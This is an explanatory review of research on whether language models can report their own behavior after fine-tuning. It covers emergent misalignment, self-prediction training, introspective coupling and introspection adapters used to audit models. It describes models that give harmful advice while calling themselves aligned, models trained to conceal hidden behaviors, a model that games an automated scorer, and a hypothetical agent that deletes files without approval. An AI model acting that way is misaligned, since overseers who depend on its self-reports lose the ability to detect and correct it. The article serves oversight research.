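Before any of this training, the models rated themselves close to zero. Their self-ratings worsened as their behavior did and improved after realignment. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and measured behavior had a rank correlation of 0.79.

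In the smaller models, though, the self-ratings recovered more than the behavior did. Realignment cut the largest trivia model's harmfulness from 0.80 to 0.18. Judging from the averages, it cut the two smaller trivia models' harmfulness only from about 0.67 to 0.55, yet Vaugrante and colleagues report that these models' self-ratings fell too. Someone who watched only the self-ratings would have concluded that realignment had worked on all three. Typical responses may have recovered more than these figures suggest, because the measure counts only the worst response in ten.

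A rating of "harmful" is also too general to predict which requests will produce harmful advice. It may not come from self-examination either. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that a model trained on bad examples may learn to call itself misaligned as just one more behavior.

### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

The match between behavior and self-description depended on the training data. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful datasets. They showed each resulting model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it more closely resembled. They also asked each model 350 sensitive questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions led to at least one harmful response.

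| Training data | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful response in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The last three models chose the aligned description every time. This may have been close to accurate for the insecure-code model, whose typical response could have been harmless. If each response had an independent 10 percent chance of being harmful, about 65 percent of questions would still produce at least one harmful response in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). By the same calculation, the security model would have given harmful responses at least 30 percent of the time and the legal model at least 22 percent, so their choice is harder to defend.

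Another test showed each model one of its actual responses next to an invented response of the opposite kind, and asked which it was more likely to produce. The insecure-code model picked its own response 97 percent of the time when that response was harmless, but only 14 percent of the time when it was harmful. The model trained on risky financial advice, by contrast, recognized 99 percent of its most harmful responses but did no better than chance on its harmless ones. Its self-description fit its harmful behavior but was no more complete than the insecure-code model's.

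The models' self-descriptions also depended on the form of the question. The three models that always chose the aligned description scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on the kind of self-rating Vaugrante and colleagues used, compared with 0.04 for the original model. An auditor who only asked the models to choose a description would have missed this large change in their ratings after training.

Weckauff and colleagues also tested self-prediction directly by asking each model, before it answered a question, how harmful a judge would find its response. All the models predicted too much harm for responses that turned out harmless and too little for harmful ones. Seeing the actual response improved their estimates only modestly, which suggests that they had trouble judging harm as well as predicting what they would write. Any forecaster that stays near the middle of the scale would show the same pattern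 of over- and underestimates, so the result is weak evidence about self-knowledge.

Nobody knows which property of the data separates the two groups. One theory is that harmful training strengthens a malicious character the model learned from its original training text, and the model then answers questions about itself as that character would. This would explain the models that called themselves misaligned, but not the others. In a preliminary analysis of the models' internal activations, harmful behavior and self-assessment varied almost independently, so training might shift one without the other. The split also appeared, less sharply, in Llama 3.1 70B. But the descriptions of misaligned systems drew on subjects such as gender stereotypes, and Weckauff and colleagues concede that models may have reacted to surface features of the text.

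Training can also change a model's self-description with little change in its behavior. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 600 examples of an AI claiming to be conscious before training it on the harmful data. The resulting models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful data, but their share of harmful responses was almost the same.

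### The fixed-point problem

Blandfort and Pawar tried to correct a model's self-descriptions by measuring its behavior and training it to report the results. They ran into what they call a fixed-point problem, because the training also changed the model's behavior.

The error of a self-prediction after such training has two parts:

error = (prediction − old rate) + (old rate − new rate)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer's model deletes files without asking in 20 percent of jobs, and its developer trains it to report that figure. Afterward the model predicts 22 percent, but the training has raised the actual rate to 32 percent. The prediction is 10 points too low: (22 − 20) + (20 − 32) = −10. The first term is the difference between the prediction and the record used in training, and the second is the change in behavior since that record was made. A developer who checks the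 prediction against the training record will find an error of only 2 points.

The two parts can also offset each other. A prediction of 28 percent would have fit the record worse, by 8 points, but its total error would have been only −4 points. So evaluators should score a trained model on fresh measurements of its behavior.

The developer could measure the behavior again and repeat the training from the original model with the new figure. Suppose training on a reported rate of r percent leaves the model with an actual rate of 26 + 0.3r percent. Training on 20 gives 32, training on 32 gives 35.6, and training on 35.6 gives about 36.7. The figures approach 37.1 percent, the fixed point, where the reported and actual rates match. Each round here removes 70 percent of the remaining error. If each extra point in the reported rate moved the behavior by more than a point, the figures would not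 converge.

Blandfort and Pawar report one round for each of four models. They used a set of yes-or-no questions about many behaviors, some worded so that "yes" endorses the behavior and others so that "no" does. Their target was how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when the endorsing answer was "yes" than when it was "no". They chose this because it varies widely between models, so knowing how AI assistants usually behave would not help much in predicting it. In training, they showed a model several questions of one kind, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes", and gave its measured rate as the correct answer.

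The table gives the correlations on 40 categories of behavior left out of the training. The last column shows how much the training changed the target.

| Model | Before training, with its own behavior | After training, with its new behavior | After training, with the training target | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
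| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behavior. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behavior changed most, still partly describes its old behavior. The figures do not clearly support this. If "training target" means the old behavior, as their text implies, Llama's predictions fit its new behavior better than its old, and only Qwen's show the expected lag. Correlations would also not show a uniform rise or fall in the rates.

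A model's self-predictions can appear to improve partly because training has made its behavior more like that of other models. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Gemma's self-predictions and its behavior rose by 0.41. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Gemma's also rose, by 0.12, because Gemma had come to act more like them. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29, and the same calculation leaves gains of between 0.07 and 0.14 for the other three models. The gains did not appear consistently on exam accuracy or on giving way to users.

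### Explanations that follow the behavior

Developers do not always need new records of a model's behavior to keep its self-descriptions current after a change. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on fixed explanations of the models' earlier behavior. The models' own explanations came to fit their current behavior better than they fit the earlier behavior.

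Their main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and multiple-choice questions with an added line such as "Hint: A". The researchers recorded the model's answers with and without the hint. They then asked the model how its answer would change if the hint were removed, and trained it to give the reply that matched their records. The model is predicting a single answer of its own, although the researchers call this an explanation.

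The training minimizes a loss with two terms:

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

Here M₀ is the original model and M is the model being trained. In the first term, q is the question about removing the hint and e is the explanation that is correct for M₀. The term is small when M gives e a high probability.

The second term, the behavioral regularizer, penalizes M for answering ordinary prompts x differently from M₀. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities of the answers y have not changed. If M₀ chose between two answers with probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, a shift to 60 and 40 percent would give a divergence of about 0.09, and a shift to 50 and 50 percent about 0.19. The researchers normally set the penalty's weight, λ, to 1.

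The regularizer reduced the drift but did not eliminate it, so Guo and colleagues scored each explanation twice, against the trained model's current behavior (Self) and against the original model's behavior (Orig). Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times. The explanation "my answer would change to B" is correct for the original model, and "my answer would stay B" is correct for the trained one. Guo and colleagues use the term "introspective coupling" for a Self score that is higher than the Orig score.

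The two scores can differ only where the old and new behavior require different explanations. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior rather than its old behavior 79 percent of the time in the hint experiment. They did so 82 percent of the time when the model explained how a system prompt affected its moral verdict on a Reddit poster, and 63 percent of the time when it explained how a user's stated role affected whether it refused a request. Nobody had given the model any explanations of its new behavior.

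Without the regularizer, the result reversed, and the trained model's explanations fit the original model better than they fit the trained model. This is the lag that Blandfort and Pawar warned about. During training without the regularizer, the model gave the same pair of answers as the original only about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 86 percent with it.

The new behavior might just have become easier to predict. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on the regularized model's behavior and explanations. The copy explained the regularized model correctly 78.5 percent of the time, while the regularized model explained itself correctly about 88 percent of the time. This comparison is stricter than one between unrelated models, because a fresh copy of the same model is about as similar as an outside predictor can be.

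There is also some evidence that the trained model produced its explanations partly with the same computation that produced its answers, as self-simulation would require. The researchers copied internal activations from one prompt to another and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and its explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 with the regularizer, 0.53 without it and 0.20 in the original model. The match between the effects was less clear for the answer the model gives without the hint, where it appeared in only one direction of copying.

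### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues proposed that coupling depends on how well the training explanations match the model's current behavior. To test this, they rewrote the explanations at every training step so that a chosen share matched that behavior and the rest were wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent matched. At 60 percent or less, the explanations described both the old and the new behavior poorly.

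This threshold probably won't hold in every setting. The experiment used a learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) five times higher than usual, because wrong explanations did little damage at the usual rate. In another experiment, the researchers replaced Qwen's explanations with ones based on the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B. The two models behaved the same way only 53 percent of the time. Coupling still appeared, although Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 percent. Explanations from a real model may do less harm than random errors because their mistakes are more consistent.

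A test of different learning rates gives more direct evidence against the hypothesis. Higher rates made the model drift further from the behavior described in its training explanations, so coupling should have weakened. Instead, the gap between the Self and Orig scores grew, because the Orig score fell faster than the Self score. At the lowest rate there was no gap. Guo and colleagues present this as counter-evidence and suggest that large updates may lead the model to reuse the computation behind its answers.

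Coupling also depended on the fine-tuning method. Most of the experiments changed all of the model's weights. When the researchers instead trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, coupling appeared only if the adapter was fairly large (rank 96 or more). Models with smaller adapters also drifted, but their explanations did not change to match.

In further tests, the researchers added new behavior during the explanation training. In one, they taught the model answers to nonsense questions, such as one about classifying a "sorvian crystal specimen", without explaining those answers. The model then correctly explained 90.5 percent of its answers to these questions and 79.8 percent of its answers to new nonsense questions, for which it had seen neither answers nor explanations. A model with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions predicted the first model's answers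 no better than chance.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The model followed the hint on unfamiliar questions, so predicting that its answer would change without the hint would be right about 75 percent of the time. But a correct explanation also had to name the answer the model would give instead, and the original model named that answer only 23.8 percent of the time.

In four more realistic tests, Guo and colleagues mixed in ordinary training text, such as real chat logs or unusually warm replies. The model's behavior shifted each time, and its explanations fit the new behavior better than the old. This suggests that a developer could add one fixed set of explanations to a training run, and the model's self-descriptions would stay current as its behavior changed. The added computing is modest at this scale, since most runs took less than eight hours on at most two high-end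 graphics processors. However, of the two resulting models checked for side effects, one scored about 5 percentage points lower on math word problems and 7 lower on a test of truthfulness.

The method depends on behavior that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, the correct explanation is nearly always "my answer would not change", and the model can learn to give that explanation without examining anything. The engineer would have the same problem if her model skipped the approval step in only 1 percent of jobs.

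### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Blandfort and Pawar warn that a trained model may describe how it behaved before training, while Guo and colleagues find that explanations follow the model's current behavior. Much of the difference comes from what they asked the models to predict. Guo and colleagues gave a model the full prompt and asked it to predict a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate across many questions. When Blandfort and Pawar instead trained models to predict single answers, the models learned the task well. Llama's accuracy rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation for its general tendencies barely moved, from +0.18 to +0.19. Even a model that perfectly predicts its answers to single prompts might therefore not give the engineer a reliable rate.

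The training also differed. Blandfort and Pawar used low-rank adapters and mention no penalty for changes in behavior. Guo's results would predict a lag under those conditions, and Qwen2.5 72B showed one. But Llama had the largest drift and apparently no lag, so the missing penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Guo's learning-rate result, which also combined large drift with strong coupling, remains unexplained. The scores are hard to compare directly because one study correlates rates across categories and the other counts exact matches on single questions.

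In Guo's experiments, the behavior changed while the model was still training on explanations, whereas the engineer's update comes a month later. The closest test of that situation is the 2024 experiment by Binder and colleagues, in which later fine-tuning moved a model's self-predictions only part of the way toward its new behavior. A developer who wants coupling to last should probably include explanation data in every update, but neither of the newer studies tested a series of updates.

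### Adapters that report what training changed

The fixed-point problem arises because the same weights produce both the model's behavior and its reports about that behavior. A developer can avoid it by putting the reporting skill in an adapter, attaching the adapter only to ask the model about its behavior, and removing it before the model resumes its normal tasks, so that its behavior on those tasks doesn't change.

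In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained such an adapter on thousands of fine-tuned copies of a model. Each copy had learned to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter to make each copy answer correctly when asked what topic it had been trained on. On 100 new copies, the answers scored an average of 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 without the adapter. The adapter worked almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code, so it had not just learned to look for codes.

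Training an adapter to answer this one question took 4,660 fine-tuned copies of the model. A second adapter, which summarized news stories that a model had learned, took 8,760. Each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got broader results from fewer but more varied copies. They trained their main adapter on about 600 fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B in six categories, with behaviors ranging from harmless quirks to dangerous advice. They then tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained not to confess their hidden behaviors. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behavior in 59 percent of attempts, though it could make ten guesses in each. The rate for the next-best tool was 53 percent.

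One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit flaws in an automated scoring system. The model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but even with the adapter it never stated the goal behind them, getting high scores. A person relying on its answers would have learned about some of its habits but might not have foreseen its behavior in new situations, where the goal matters most.

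The adapter is also worse at reporting old behaviors than new ones. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviors, introducing them either before or after the adapter was trained. Between 22 and 26 percent of responses mentioned the behavior when it was introduced afterward, compared with only 8 to 10 percent when it was already there. This makes the adapter suitable for finding out what an update changed, but not whether the previous version already deleted files without asking.

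The adapter also produces false alarms. With one version of it, two models trained to hide their abilities reported doing something like this in 33.0 percent of responses, but comparable models without that behavior did so in 15.8 percent. Even a correct report doesn't include how often the behavior occurs, so the developer still has to measure that. Developers can use one trained adapter to question many models fine-tuned from the same base, but a new base model would presumably need its own.

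### Logs and repeated tests

A simpler approach is to give the model a log of what it has done. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model that can look up its own behavioral record might describe itself accurately even if it cannot introspect. In their main experiments, such records improved self-predictions, though an outside analyst made better use of them. The developer has to measure the behavior and store the results, and the log takes up space in the context.

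A log is most likely to mislead just after an update, because its entries still describe the previous version. Marking each entry with the version that produced it would help, but the new version starts with no entries. A log also leaves out situations the model has not encountered. Reading the log might also change the model's behavior, since the portfolio experiments by Arike and colleagues suggested that models imitate their own earlier actions. The engineer could avoid this by showing the log only to a separate copy that makes the forecast.

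Retesting each new version is the most direct way to find out what has changed, because it does not depend on the model's self-descriptions. But it can take a lot of running time. Suppose unapproved deletions rise from 5 to 10 percent of jobs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level, the engineer would need about 435 jobs from each version. At six hours per job, each update would require about 2,600 hours of running time. Short jobs would take much less time but might miss a change that appears only late in a long job.

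Small samples are especially risky after harmful training. Weckauff and colleagues found that every model in their experiments looked more harmful when they counted the worst of ten responses than when they took only one. Even repeated tests reveal only the behaviors that somebody has thought to test.

The engineer could use her testing time better by asking both versions the same fixed questions and first testing the subjects where their answers differ. This takes very little effort, and the shifted self-ratings in both studies of harmful training suggest that it would catch some real changes. But the models trained on security and legal advice chose the aligned description, as a well-behaved model would, so an unchanged answer doesn't justify skipping the test.
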